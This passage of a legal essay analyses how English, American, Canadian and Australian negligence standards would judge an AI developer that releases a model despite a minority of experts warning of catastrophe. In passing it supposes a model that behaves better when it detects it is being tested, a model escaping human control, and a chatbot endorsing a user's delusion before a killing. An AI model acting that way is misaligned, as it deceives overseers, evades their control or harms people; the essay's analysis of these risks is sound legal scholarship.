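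Sachs's words support someone warning of an AI catastrophe about as much as anything in the English cases. But the doctor in *Hucks* knew the dangerous organisms were there. A developer that sincerely doubts that the danger exists could reply that it was not knowingly taking a grave risk.

Courts still apply the same reasoning. Mondaq's *Hobson v Hammond and another* describes a 2025 decision about a GP who did not examine a patient whose symptoms pointed to pelvic inflammatory disease. The GP's expert testified that a responsible body of GPs would also have left out the examination. The judge found the GP negligent under *Bolam* alone, and added that the omission also did not withstand logical analysis.

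A second group of cases concerns experts who did not properly weigh the risks. In *Marriott v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1999), a man still had headaches, lethargy and little appetite eight days after injuring his head in a fall. His GP left him at home and told his wife to telephone if he got worse. A lesion inside his skull then left him paralysed. The GP's expert thought leaving him at home was reasonable. In Mulheron's summary of the case, this opinion lacked logic because a mistake could be catastrophic and a hospital could readily have scanned him.

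*Marriott* is a useful precedent for someone who wants a developer to test a model further, because the court considered how bad the outcome could be and how easily a test could have revealed the danger. The analogy weakens as testing becomes more expensive or less informative. A brain scan is routine and usually shows whether there is a lesion, whereas the testing in the invented example costs $500 million and would remove only a tenth of the risk.

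The experts may also have given too much weight to the risk of taking a precaution. In *Reynolds v North Tyneside Health Authority* (2002), staff feared infection, so they did not carry out a vaginal examination on a pregnant woman with complications. The baby was asphyxiated during birth. The court found the omission illogical because the risk of infection was extremely small. Similarly, a developer that said it could not delay a release because a rival might overtake it would need evidence of how serious that risk was.

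When professionals adopt a practice because it suits them, following it does not prove prudence if its risks are "foreseeable and readily avoided". Mulheron quotes this principle from a Scottish decision, *Scott v Lothian University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2006). The leading example, from outside medicine, is *Edward Wong Finance Co Ltd v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984). Solicitors in Hong Kong paid over their client's money in return for a promise that the other side's solicitor would send the property documents later. That solicitor absconded with the money. Almost every firm in Hong Kong completed transactions this way because it was quick and convenient. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Hong Kong, still found the client's solicitors negligent, because the risk was obvious and they could have guarded against it. Fordham suspects that judges were more willing to condemn this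 practice because, as lawyers, they understood it.

Professionals may also put their own view of what is best ahead of what the people affected would want to know. In *AB v Leeds Teaching Hospital NHS Trust* (2004), which Mulheron also discusses, hospitals had kept organs from dead children whose parents had agreed to post-mortem examinations without knowing that this might happen. Many doctors thought it kinder not to tell the parents. The judge held that a blanket practice of saying nothing was not justified, however widespread. The case concerned disclosure to grieving parents, so it offers only limited guidance on whether a company may take a physical risk.

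Courts do accept some excuses for a poor outcome. In *DA v North East London Strategic Health Authority* (2005), a baby suffered brain damage while staff were dealing with other obstetric emergencies, and the court found no breach. A developer could seldom rely on this excuse, because it usually chooses when to release a model and how many people will test it.

### *Ebanks-Blake v Calder*

In *Ebanks-Blake v Calder*, Mrs Justice Lambert (2025) found Professor James Calder, a leading orthopaedic surgeon, negligent even though another eminent specialist strongly supported him. Sylvan Ebanks-Blake, a striker for Wolverhampton Wanderers, had broken a bone in his lower left leg in April 2013. An earlier injury had left his ankle stiff, but it did not hurt and he had been playing well. Calder repaired the fracture and also operated inside the ankle joint, where he removed scar tissue and loose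 cartilage and made tiny holes in the exposed bone to stimulate new growth (microfracture). Ebanks-Blake then suffered ankle pain that limited his career. He accepted that the fracture had to be repaired but argued that Calder should have left the joint alone.

Several findings against Calder had little to do with the logic of his expert's opinion. The expert, Professor Ribbans, had written a supportive report without looking at the MRI images, relying instead on Calder's account of them and on a radiology report that Calder did not have when he operated. He also failed to mention that specialists recommended microfracture only after non-surgical treatment had failed. Lambert concluded that Ribbans's enthusiasm for the procedure and respect for Calder had clouded his judgment. She also preferred the claimant's radiologist to the defendant's, and found that the recent damage to the joint was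 much less serious than the defence claimed. A court could make findings like these against any expert witness, whether or not *Bolitho* applied.

Other findings did concern the logic of the decision. Ribbans's main reason for operating inside the ankle was to check whether the joint between the two lower leg bones was unstable. But Calder had written in a letter that he thought this joint was normal, and an examination under anaesthetic confirmed it. Lambert called it "wholly illogical" to use an invasive procedure to inspect a structure the surgeon believed was normal.

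Lambert then compared surgery with non-surgical treatment. Ribbans put the chance that non-surgical treatment would succeed at between 45% and 55%, though he thought other features of the injury made this optimistic. He put the chance that microfracture would fail to return the player to elite football at 33%. Those figures alone seem to favour surgery, but a surgeon could not put back the tissue he had removed, and a patient who waited could still have the operation later if his ankle became painful. The scar tissue was also helping to stabilise the joint, and the damaged area of cartilage was larger than ideal for microfracture. She held that the decision to operate was "neither reasonable nor logical".

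It is unclear how much the result depended on *Bolitho*. Lambert found the claimant's expert balanced and accepted his evidence, which comes close to preferring one expert to another. Under *Maynard*, that preference alone cannot establish negligence. Talalay, in *Three lessons from ex-footballer's successful clinical negligence claim*, calls the judgment a forceful reminder of *Bolitho*, but concedes that Ribbans's reliance on the defendant's version of the facts tempers this lesson. The case is still good evidence that a court will examine the basis for an eminent expert's conclusion.

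### Whether a defendant can borrow its experts' reasons

Lambert found that Calder operated because he believed the damaged cartilage might be unstable, whether the damage was old or new. By the time of the trial, he accepted that he would not have needed to operate on the joint if the damage was old. Lambert relied on his letters and notes from 2013 rather than his witness statement, because parts of the statement matched Ribbans's report almost word for word. 7BR's *Ebanks-Blake v Professor James Calder [2025] EWHC 3327 (KB)* (2025), published by the chambers of the claimant's barrister, concludes that Ribbans's reasons did not help Calder because they had not been Calder's own.

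This is hard to reconcile with *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council*, the Court of Appeal decision that most directly addresses borrowed reasons. The council had fitted new bedroom windows in the house that Mr and Mrs Adams later rented. The windows locked with a removable key, and the parents kept them locked so that their three young children could not fall out. In October 1991 the house caught fire while the key was hanging downstairs. Mrs Adams escaped by smashing the toughened glass, but the children died. The council could have fitted handles that opened at the press of a button. According to the barrister Tony Bingham, writing in *Building*, a member of the housing staff had chosen the locks without consulting the fire service, the police or the British Standards.

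Three experts criticised the choice of lock, and three others thought a window of that size was best kept locked if small children were around. Lord Justice Sedley would have found the council negligent because nobody at the design stage had considered whether a family might be unable to open the window in an emergency, or compared the key with a button. He thought the council could not claim to have chosen reasonably between alternatives it had never considered.

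The other two judges disagreed. They asked whether a skilled person could reasonably have chosen that window, and they thought it didn't matter whether the council had consulted anyone. Law Gazette's *Landlord and tenant* reports that the council could rely on *Bolam* even though it was not a qualified professional and had not reasoned as one would have. This was because skilled and careful people had made the same choice in most cases across the country, and there were competing needs to let people out, stop children falling and keep burglars away.

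The majority's approach has some logic, because if a careful designer would have chosen the same window, the council's failure to think about it made no difference to the family. Similarly, the health authority in *Bolitho* won by giving reasons not to intubate a child whom Dr Horn never came to see.

*Ebanks-Blake* does not overturn this approach. A High Court judge is bound by the Court of Appeal, and Lambert did not rely only on Calder's original reasons. She also found that the injuries he could have identified at the time did not justify the operation, so he would have lost even if the law had let him use every reason his expert offered.

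So a developer that never thought about a warning might still be able to rely on reasons that its experts work out before trial. But *Adams* is a weaker precedent for a developer than it first appears, because the council chose a common kind of window whose merits other people had presumably considered. A company that releases a model with new capabilities may have no established practice to rely on. Also, in the reported facts, nobody warned the council about the locks before it fitted them. Sedley's approach is more persuasive when the defendant did receive a specific warning.

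A defendant's inaction can also deprive the court of evidence. If Dr Horn had examined Patrick, she might have noticed something that changed her mind. Spencer argues that a court should resolve this kind of uncertainty against the defendant. He relies on *Armory v Delamirie*, an old case in which a jeweller refused to return a jewel that a chimney sweep had found. The judge told the jury to presume that the jewel was of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced it. On the same reasoning, a developer that had carelessly skipped a test could not simply assert that the test would have found nothing. The House of Lords did not adopt a presumption like this in *Bolitho*, so it remains a proposal.

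### Questions for a developer that dismisses a warning

If a court applied the logical-basis test to a developer by analogy, it would probably first ask whether the supporting experts had answered the minority's argument. Suppose the 20 worried experts in the invented example have evidence that the model behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it. If the 80 reply that the model passed all its tests, they have not answered the argument, because the 20 would expect it to pass. A better reply would be that researchers had monitored the model when it had no sign of being tested and found that it behaved no differently. A judge can see that only the second reply addresses the argument, without having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

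The court would also want to know what evidence the experts had examined and which model it concerned. An expert who read only the company's summary of its test results would be in much the same position as Ribbans, who had not looked at the MRI images. Green's warning about out-of-date assumptions applies especially to AI, because a reassuring study of last year's model may be weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

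Under *Bolitho*, the 80 must then compare releasing the model now with delaying it for further testing, including what would happen if their estimate is wrong. Delay can also cause harm, such as by postponing a medical discovery or letting a less careful competitor get ahead. These harms are the developer's nearest equivalent to the dangers of intubation. The experts should also consider whether the decision is reversible, because a company that waits can still release the model later but cannot recall weights once it has published them.

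The experts must at least have considered a small probability of an enormous loss, but how much weight the court should give it is a separate question.

A court applying *Hucks* would look at cheaper precautions. The developer might have good reasons not to spend $500 million on the full programme of testing but no reason to reject a week of targeted tests, a limited release to selected customers or closer monitoring. Experts who considered only an immediate full release and the most expensive alternative would leave an obvious gap in their reasoning. But failing to take a precaution that does nothing about the danger in question is not a reason to find the developer careless.

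The developer's documents could show whether its position was consistent. If it told investors that the model could run long research projects without supervision, its experts would struggle to argue that the model was too limited to carry out the plan the minority feared. A dated memorandum that sets out the warning, the reply and the reasons for the decision would be much better evidence than a witness statement written years later. *Adams* suggests that English law does not strictly require such a memorandum, but *Ebanks-Blake* shows how badly a defendant can fare when its records and its later explanation differ.

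If the 80 can answer these questions, the developer would probably win under *Bolitho*, even if the judge found the 20 more convincing. If they cannot, their support no longer protects the developer, but the claimant would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. The 20 could give evidence on that.

The quality of a warning therefore matters more than the number of people who endorse it. If one researcher identifies a specific flaw in a company's tests and none of the 80 experts has an answer, that flaw could undermine the opinion of all 80. Twenty distinguished experts who put the risk at 1 in 100 without explaining why would give the court very little to test the majority's opinion against.

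### Whether judges can assess forecasts about AI

A sceptic might object that judges should not assess the logic of forecasts about AI. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and even specialists rely heavily on judgment. Lord Browne-Wilkinson himself said that a judge could not normally assess medical risks and benefits without expert evidence, and medicine has far more data.

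But a judge can apply *Bolitho* without making a forecast, by checking whether the experts who made one considered the relevant alternatives, used accurate facts and reasoned consistently. The claimant needs experts to point out any flaws, and the defendant's experts can respond. Parklane Plowden's *Bolitho Arguments The devil is in the expert evidence* describes a failed appeal in which the claimant had no expert evidence to undermine the body of opinion supporting the defendant.

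Courts have also insisted on a fair procedure for testing an expert's logic. In *Burne v A* (2006), a tube that drained fluid from a child's brain became blocked. His GP asked open questions instead of asking specifically about symptoms such as vomiting and headaches, and wrongly diagnosed a respiratory infection. The child suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because nobody had asked the medical experts whether the GP's approach was logical. In *Glicksman v Redbridge Health Care NHS Trust* (2001), the same court set aside a finding of negligence because the trial judge had rejected the surgeon's experts without properly explaining why. A judge who disliked a forecast about AI would likewise have to give the experts who made it a chance to reply, and then identify what was wrong with it.

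Courts also have less reason to defer to the developer's experts because the technology is new. Judges normally presume that distinguished doctors' opinions are reasonable, a presumption partly justified by the doctors' experience of treating many similar patients. No one has comparable experience of releasing a model more capable than any before it. This doesn't make the minority right, since its members lack that experience too, but it gives the court more reason to ask both sides how they reached their estimates.

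A more practical worry is that developers would not know in advance what the law required. The law firm Reynolds Porter Chamberlain raised this concern about health care after the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence over misread cervical smears in *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*. According to Insurance Times, the firm thought professionals were increasingly unable to identify the standards they had to follow. A developer would face some of the same uncertainty, but it can reduce this by asking its experts the questions above before a release, while it still has time to act on the answers.

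Logical analysis cannot resolve every disagreement between experts. In *Calver v Westwood Veterinary Group* (2000), one expert treated animals more defensively than the other. The Court of Appeal thought both opinions were capable of logical support, so it could not find negligence. The 80 and the 20 might similarly have examined the same evidence, answered each other's arguments and still reached different estimates, because they began with different assumptions about how an unfamiliar technology would behave. *Bolitho* would then give the court no reason to reject the 80, and if the professional practice test applied, the developer would win.

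## Whether developers would be judged by professional opinion

Courts have not decided whether the professional practice test covers AI developers, and the test matters only if the developer owed a duty of care to the people it harmed. A surgeon plainly owes a patient that duty, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have used the model, so a court would first have to decide whether the developer owed them one.

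### The duty to strangers in England

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. A team of barristers drafted it, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce. The statement does not bind any court, but it may still be influential. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, writes that courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. (Whittaker was himself one of the experts who supported the drafters.)

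The taskforce treats harm from misuse differently from harm that a model causes on its own. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the model, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. Liability for misuse is unlikely, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), because a criminal's independent decision will usually break the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the injury.

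The exception for a developer that could have prevented the misuse might, oddly, apply to developers that keep their models on their own servers but not to those that have published the weights, because publishing them gives up the power to prevent misuse. A claimant against a developer that published the weights would have to argue that the model was obviously dangerous at the time, and Freshfields indicates that a lack of suitable safeguards would be part of that argument.

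The taskforce is much readier to hold someone responsible when a model acts autonomously. It considers liability "highly likely" for the developer, the business deploying the model, or both, unless such acts were unforeseeable. A developer might reply that a model which learns new behaviour resembles a natural disaster, an outside event between the developer's conduct and the harm. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that in its draft the taskforce expected courts to be slow to accept this argument, because policy favours finding a legal person liable. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes the taskforce's comparison with children, whose deliberate acts do not usually break the chain of causation.

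If courts follow the taskforce, a claimant will have an easier case after a model escapes human control than after a terrorist uses one to make a weapon. A minority's warning about loss of control would also be evidence that such autonomous acts were foreseeable.

These conclusions are largely about causation, and the claimant must still show that the developer owed a duty. Mandagere reports that the developer of a general-purpose model may owe one where a foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. The taskforce thinks a duty is unlikely for "insufficiently tested" uses, which presumably means new uses that customers have not checked. If the phrase covered a developer's failure to test its own model, a developer could avoid a duty by being careless.

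The taskforce also suggests that a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has sent out software updates to address risks of harm. A&O Shearman notes that this gives companies a perverse incentive to withhold updates, but expects them to keep issuing them because failing to do so could be a breach and would make claims more likely.

Some authority also supports holding a company responsible for a danger that arises in other people's hands. A&O Shearman cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal held only that a shipbroker had arguably assumed a duty by selling a ship for scrap while knowing that it would probably go to Bangladesh, where shipbreaking yards had dangerous working practices. But the broker could predict what would happen to one ship far better than a developer can predict what millions of users will do.

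### The duty to strangers in the United States

American law starts from a general rule more favorable to strangers, set out in section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain the rule in *Operational Agency*, anyone who puts other people at risk of physical injury must be reasonably careful. The victim need not be a customer. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, writes that defendants in most negligence cases do not dispute the duty.

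Developers would have some grounds, however, for disputing that they owe a duty of care. Choi notes that a company generally has no duty to stop third parties from causing harm unless it actively increased the danger or had a special relationship, such as custody. Some courts might also hold that a developer owes no duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen when it released the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair. A catastrophe would put more pressure on judges to impose such liability than any previous case has.

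The early chatbot cases do not settle the matter. According to Fathom, an AI governance organisation, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developer knew of the product's risks and created a foreseeable danger by releasing it. But the person who died in *Garcia* was a user. Ramakrishnan cites a complaint that comes closer to the problem of harm to strangers, *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in December 2025. Its allegations are similar to Ramakrishnan's example, in which a chatbot endorses a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he then kills her. The victim in such a case may never have used the chatbot.

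### Special skill and deference

If a duty exists, the court must choose a standard of care. The taskforce keeps the usual division, in which professionals are judged by the standard of a reasonable body of their profession and others by that of a reasonable person. The professionals Pinsent Masons lists from the statement are doctors, lawyers, auditors and architects, who would normally use AI rather than build it. For developers, the taskforce refers to a "reasonable programmer". According to Mandagere, the taskforce's view is that a claim may fail if such a programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the AI would fail.

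A court can hold a developer to the skill of a reasonable programmer, which is greater than an ordinary person's, without letting other developers decide what care is enough. *Bolam* does both for doctors. Requiring special skill makes it easier to find a defendant careless, while deferring to the defendant's peers makes it harder.

English precedent gives developers a respectable argument for deference. In *Gold v Haringey Health Authority* (1987), Lord Justice Lloyd said that the *Bolam* test covers any profession or calling that requires special skill, knowledge or experience. Training one of the most capable AI models requires all three. The defendant need not belong to one of the old professions. In *Luxmoore-May v Messenger May Baverstock* (1990), provincial auctioneers sold two paintings of foxhounds for £840, and Sotheby's soon resold them as the work of George Stubbs for £88,000.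 The Court of Appeal compared the auctioneers with other competent provincial auctioneers, accepted that competent valuers can differ widely, and rejected the claim. The council in *Adams* could also rely on *Bolam*, even though it chose a window lock without taking expert advice.

The usual reason for deferring to professional opinion, that judges and jurors cannot choose between specialists, also applies to AI. Fathom notes how hard it would be for a juror to decide whether a company chose reasonable tests and safeguards ten years earlier, in a field that was then new and has since changed completely.

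The case against deference begins with the fact that AI developers, unlike doctors, are not licensed. To practise medicine, a doctor must complete a settled course of training and obtain a licence, which the regulator can take away. This gives a court some assurance that doctors who support a defendant are competent and have something to lose by defending bad practice. Choi observes that the people who build AI models range from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts, and they have no common curriculum or disciplinary body.

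A federal court in New Jersey rejected a similar analogy in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register Corp.* (1979), where a customer sued over a computer system that did not work properly. The court declined to recognise a tort of "computer malpractice", reasoning that work does not become a profession merely because it is technically complex and important to business. A developer would want professional status for its own protection, which is a less attractive reason to extend it than the customer's aim of increasing the supplier's liability.

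A patient usually chooses a doctor, agrees to the treatment and stands to benefit if it works, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk, and many may have gained little from the model. This is a good reason for a court to give less weight to developers' own view of what risks are acceptable.

Neither objection is decisive in English law. Courts apply *Bolam* to auctioneers, who need no equivalent of a medical licence, and to engineers and architects, who can endanger passers-by who never hired them. A claimant would do better to argue that the particular decision did not call for special skill. In *Michael Hyde & Associates v J D Williams & Co* (2000), architects had approved a warehouse heating system that discoloured the textiles stored there. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence without applying *Bolam*, because deciding whether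 to investigate the risk of discolouration further did not require an architect's expertise.

On that approach, a court might apply *Bolam* to technical matters, such as how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or how to detect deception in a test. Deciding whether to investigate a serious warning before release looks more like the decision in *Michael Hyde*, because a careful company director could make it using technical evidence, without expertise in machine learning. This seems the best reading of the English cases, though a developer would argue that the decision to investigate is inseparable from a technical judgment about whether the warning is credible.

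### Choi's case for a customary standard

Choi offers the most direct argument for treating developers like doctors. He thinks the ordinary standard of reasonable care works well when a community broadly agrees on how to behave, but less well when opinion is "deeply fractured". His main example is software, where years of attempts to define reasonable development have failed and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* similarly attributes the difficulty of suing software developers partly to the lack of a clear standard of care.

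Choi notes that courts deal with this kind of disagreement in medicine and law by using "customary care". A practitioner is liable only for departing from an established custom, and following a minority school of thought is enough to avoid liability. He argues that customary care may suit AI better because methods are changing quickly and companies and uses vary so much that a single standard would be hard to find. It would also give different approaches room to develop.

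Choi does not think this would let the industry regulate itself, because experts would have to describe the industry's customs in court, which would bring its practices into the open. Courts could also still hold developers liable for practices so plainly unacceptable that nobody needs an expert to recognise them. Choi would like someone to compile a list of such practices for AI, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity. Ramakrishnan lists Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) and an earlier article by Choi as proposals for a professional standard.

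One difficulty is that a customary standard requires developers to have shared practices. Choi cites the risk management framework in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, concedes that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risks. If developers do not agree on how to measure a danger, their practices are weak evidence of how to control it. Choi also gives reasons to expect more agreement in AI than in software generally. All commercial systems use machine learning, the most capable models have similar designs, and the community of developers is fairly small. But if agreement does emerge, there will be less need to depart from the ordinary standard.

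Choi's argument also suits disputes about method better than disputes about danger. Suppose one team writes detailed specifications and another prefers rapid prototypes. If neither method is clearly safer, a court has little reason to condemn either team. But when some experts think a model could kill a million people and others disagree, the dispute is about safety itself. A rule that protects every established school of thought would then let a developer choose whichever school demanded the fewest precautions, while strangers would bear the consequences.

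Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence against its rivals. Most of his argument is not about a professional standard, but parts of it bear on Choi's proposal. He values negligence because its broad duty of reasonable care can cover internal use, stolen weights and open release, and can account for a model's benefits to outsiders. He would reduce the role of experts in some cases. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by acting as only a criminal would, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would help few victims of misuse, because a model that follows a terrorist's instructions may be working as designed.

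He also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This problem arises under any form of negligence, but judging developers by custom could make it worse. If every company avoided looking for a danger, that would become the custom, and each company could cite the others in its defence.

### When a whole industry is careless

Outside the professions, courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather reports had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The court found that prudent masters who had heard the warnings would have taken shelter.

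The tugs' owner could fairly say that many other tugs had no receivers either. Judge Learned Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable, but that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that courts must decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so necessary that a defendant who omits them is not excused even if everyone else omits them too.

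Some tugs carried receivers, so Hand did not need to condemn a universal practice. Where some owners had thought a device necessary, he said, the court could at least find that "they were right, and the others too slack". This is about as close as a leading case comes to letting a careful minority set the standard for everyone. If two of the five largest developers ran a certain test before release and three did not, a court could treat the testing by the two as evidence against the other three.

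The minority in *The T.J. Hooper* had some advantages over people who warn of AI catastrophe. Everyone accepted that storms sank barges, so Hand did not have to decide whether the danger was real. Receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable. The minority had also adopted the precaution, whereas a critic who publishes a paper has only recommended one. Choi thinks a reasonable AI modeller need not use cutting-edge research, particularly if it is not yet well established in practice. That seems right for an experimental safety technique that may not work. But a developer should not be able to reject a simple, proven precaution just because its competitors have not adopted it.

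Custom deserves even less weight if competition produced it. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. If a practice spread this way, its popularity would be evidence that companies feared falling behind, but not of whether the practice was safe. English judges reached a similar conclusion in *Edward Wong*, where almost every solicitor in Hong Kong took the same convenient risk.

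Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that skips a test its competitors run will therefore find it hard to defend that choice. Running only the usual tests gives a developer some evidence in its favour but doesn't guarantee that a court will find it careful enough.

### Intermediate rules

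Several courts and legislatures have adopted rules between *Bolam* and *The T.J. Hooper*. In *ter Neuzen v Korn* (1995), a patient in Vancouver caught HIV through artificial insemination in January 1985. Her doctor had followed the standard practice in Canada at the time. A jury found him negligent, but the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that order. The Supreme Court held that judges and juries generally cannot find a standard medical practice negligent when the issue is highly technical and beyond their ordinary experience. They can if the practice is "fraught with obvious risks", so that anyone could see, without clinical expertise, that it leaves out a simple precaution.

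The Canadian rule depends on how technical the criticism is. A claimant could probably ask a jury to condemn a developer for giving a dangerous model unrestricted internet access during a test. A criticism of how the developer measured deception would be much harder to put to a jury if other developers measured it the same way.

In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), which also involved HIV, the Colorado Supreme Court gave the claimant more scope to challenge professional practice. The patient had received infected blood in 1983. The court treated the blood bank as a professional and presumed that following the practice of other blood banks was reasonable. But the patient could rebut that presumption by calling experts to show that the whole profession's standard was unreasonably deficient because it omitted available precautions that would have given much better protection. The case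 may be the closest medical analogy to AI development, since a blood bank is an organisation that supplies something potentially dangerous to people it never meets.

New South Wales went further in protecting defendants. Australian courts had moved away from *Bolam* in the 1990s, and the state's parliament brought back a modified version in section 5O of the Civil Liability Act 2002. A person practising a profession is not liable for a professional service if they acted in a way that was "widely accepted in Australia by peer professional opinion as competent professional practice". The opinion need not be universal, and two conflicting opinions can both be widely accepted. A defendant cannot rely on an opinion that the court considers irrational.

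The requirement of wide acceptance is stricter than English law, under which the support of 11 spinal surgeons may be enough. But the exception for irrational opinion is narrow. In *South Western Sydney Local Health District v Gould* (2018), the trial judge found it irrational for experts to support the antibiotics that a hospital gave an injured child. The New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the finding and made clear that a judge can't call an opinion irrational just because the judge prefers the other side's reasoning.

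A developer would have trouble even reaching that exception, because the section protects professional services and a company that trains a model for its own use is not obviously providing a service to anyone. Section 5P also removes the protection from claims that a professional failed to warn of a risk of death or injury.

### Recent proposals for AI

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explicitly applies *Bolam* to developers. The paper is mainly about criminal law, specifically who is responsible when an AI agent plans a crime and hires people online to carry out parts of it. On negligence, Krook argues that developers are experts and so probably have a different standard of care from ordinary users. They owe a duty to their customers and perhaps to third parties. A developer could defend itself by showing that it had followed accepted industry practice, such as a future NIST standard,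 but that practice would have to withstand "logical scrutiny", even if every technology company followed it.

The last point is sound under either standard, since *Bolitho* and *The T.J. Hooper* both allow a court to reject what everyone in a field does. The step before it is weaker, because Krook infers from the developers' expertise that *Bolam* would protect them, without addressing licensing, the missing client relationship or the difference between technical and business decisions. The paper also treats industry standards as the likely source of accepted practice, and notes that companies are already developing them for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Following such a standard shows that a company did what others do, but an expert would still have to explain why that was adequate for a particular model.

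Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the observable features of the AI system itself as evidence about the people who built and used it. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A court would trace each contribution to the harm on a graph that connects the people, companies and AI systems involved.

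This could make a trial depend less on the opinions of other developers, because the parties could examine which safeguards the model had and how they failed. But someone would still have to say which safeguards it should have had. Two models with identical safeguards may pose very different risks if one is far more capable, and experts who disagree about catastrophic risk would also disagree about which safeguards each model needs.

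### The invented example under each standard

In the invented example, 80 experts thought a catastrophic accident very unlikely and 20 were far more worried. The developer released its model without spending $500 million on delay and testing. The table covers the case where the developer owed the victims a duty and all 80 experts consider the release proper.

| Standard | What the court would ask | Likely result |
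|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* with *Bolitho* | Does a responsible body of experts accept the release, for reasons that withstand analysis? | The developer wins if the 80 have answered the minority's argument and considered cheaper precautions. |
| Section 5O | Was this a professional service, performed in a way that is widely accepted in Australia? | The developer probably gets no protection, because releasing a model may not be a professional service. If it is one, the 80 are probably enough, provided that Australian experts share their view. |
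| *ter Neuzen* | Is it standard practice to release such models without this testing, and are the risks obvious to anyone? | The developer wins if the practice is standard, because estimating the risk is a technical matter. |
| *Quintana* | Can experts show that the industry's standard leaves out much better protection? | The 20 can testify against the standard, and the jury decides. |
| Ordinary reasonable care | Would a reasonable developer have paid for the delay and testing? | Either side could win. |

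The test in *ter Neuzen* and *Quintana* depends on what other developers do, which the example does not specify. The 80 experts' opinion is not a practice. If the model is the first of its kind, there may be no standard practice to follow, and the court would have to apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

Suppose next that the testing costs $500. Under the ordinary standard the developer would almost certainly lose, since even the 80 accept that the accident is possible and that testing would reduce the risk. A Canadian jury could probably also find against the developer, because a layperson can see that the precaution was worth taking. In England the 80 would have to explain why they thought it proper to skip the testing to save $500, and *Hucks v Cole* suggests that a judge would not accept a poor explanation.

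If the testing costs $500 million, the 20 have their best chance under the ordinary standard. The jury may find their evidence more convincing, whereas under *Maynard* an English judge could not find negligence merely for preferring it. But the jury may equally prefer the 80, and it need not find the developer careless just because the minority is well qualified.

The jury could also accept the 80 experts' estimate and still find against the developer. Under the ordinary standard, the experts' approval of the release is only evidence, and the jury decides for itself whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people justified the extra testing.

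American courts would probably use the ordinary standard, because the professional one remains a proposal by scholars. The outcome in England is harder to predict. A judge might rely on *Gold* and *Adams* to apply *Bolam* to the whole decision, or on *Michael Hyde* to confine it to the technical parts.

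## How far experts are divided about catastrophic AI risk

Real experts are harder to sort than the 80 unworried and 20 worried experts in the invented example, partly because news reports and some surveys conflate three claims: that a catastrophe is likely, that its chance is too large to ignore, and that developers should slow down or stop. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% thinks it unlikely. She may still think 5% is far too high to ignore, yet oppose a slowdown because she doubts it would help.

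Someone suing for negligence rarely has to prove that harm was likely, because reasonable people take precautions against many unlikely harms. A developer may therefore fail to answer a warning by pointing out that most experts consider a catastrophe improbable, since its critics may not have claimed that one was likely.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, described experts as divided on loss of control over AI. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

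### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The most widely cited figures come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. They asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of participants gave it at least 10%. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%.

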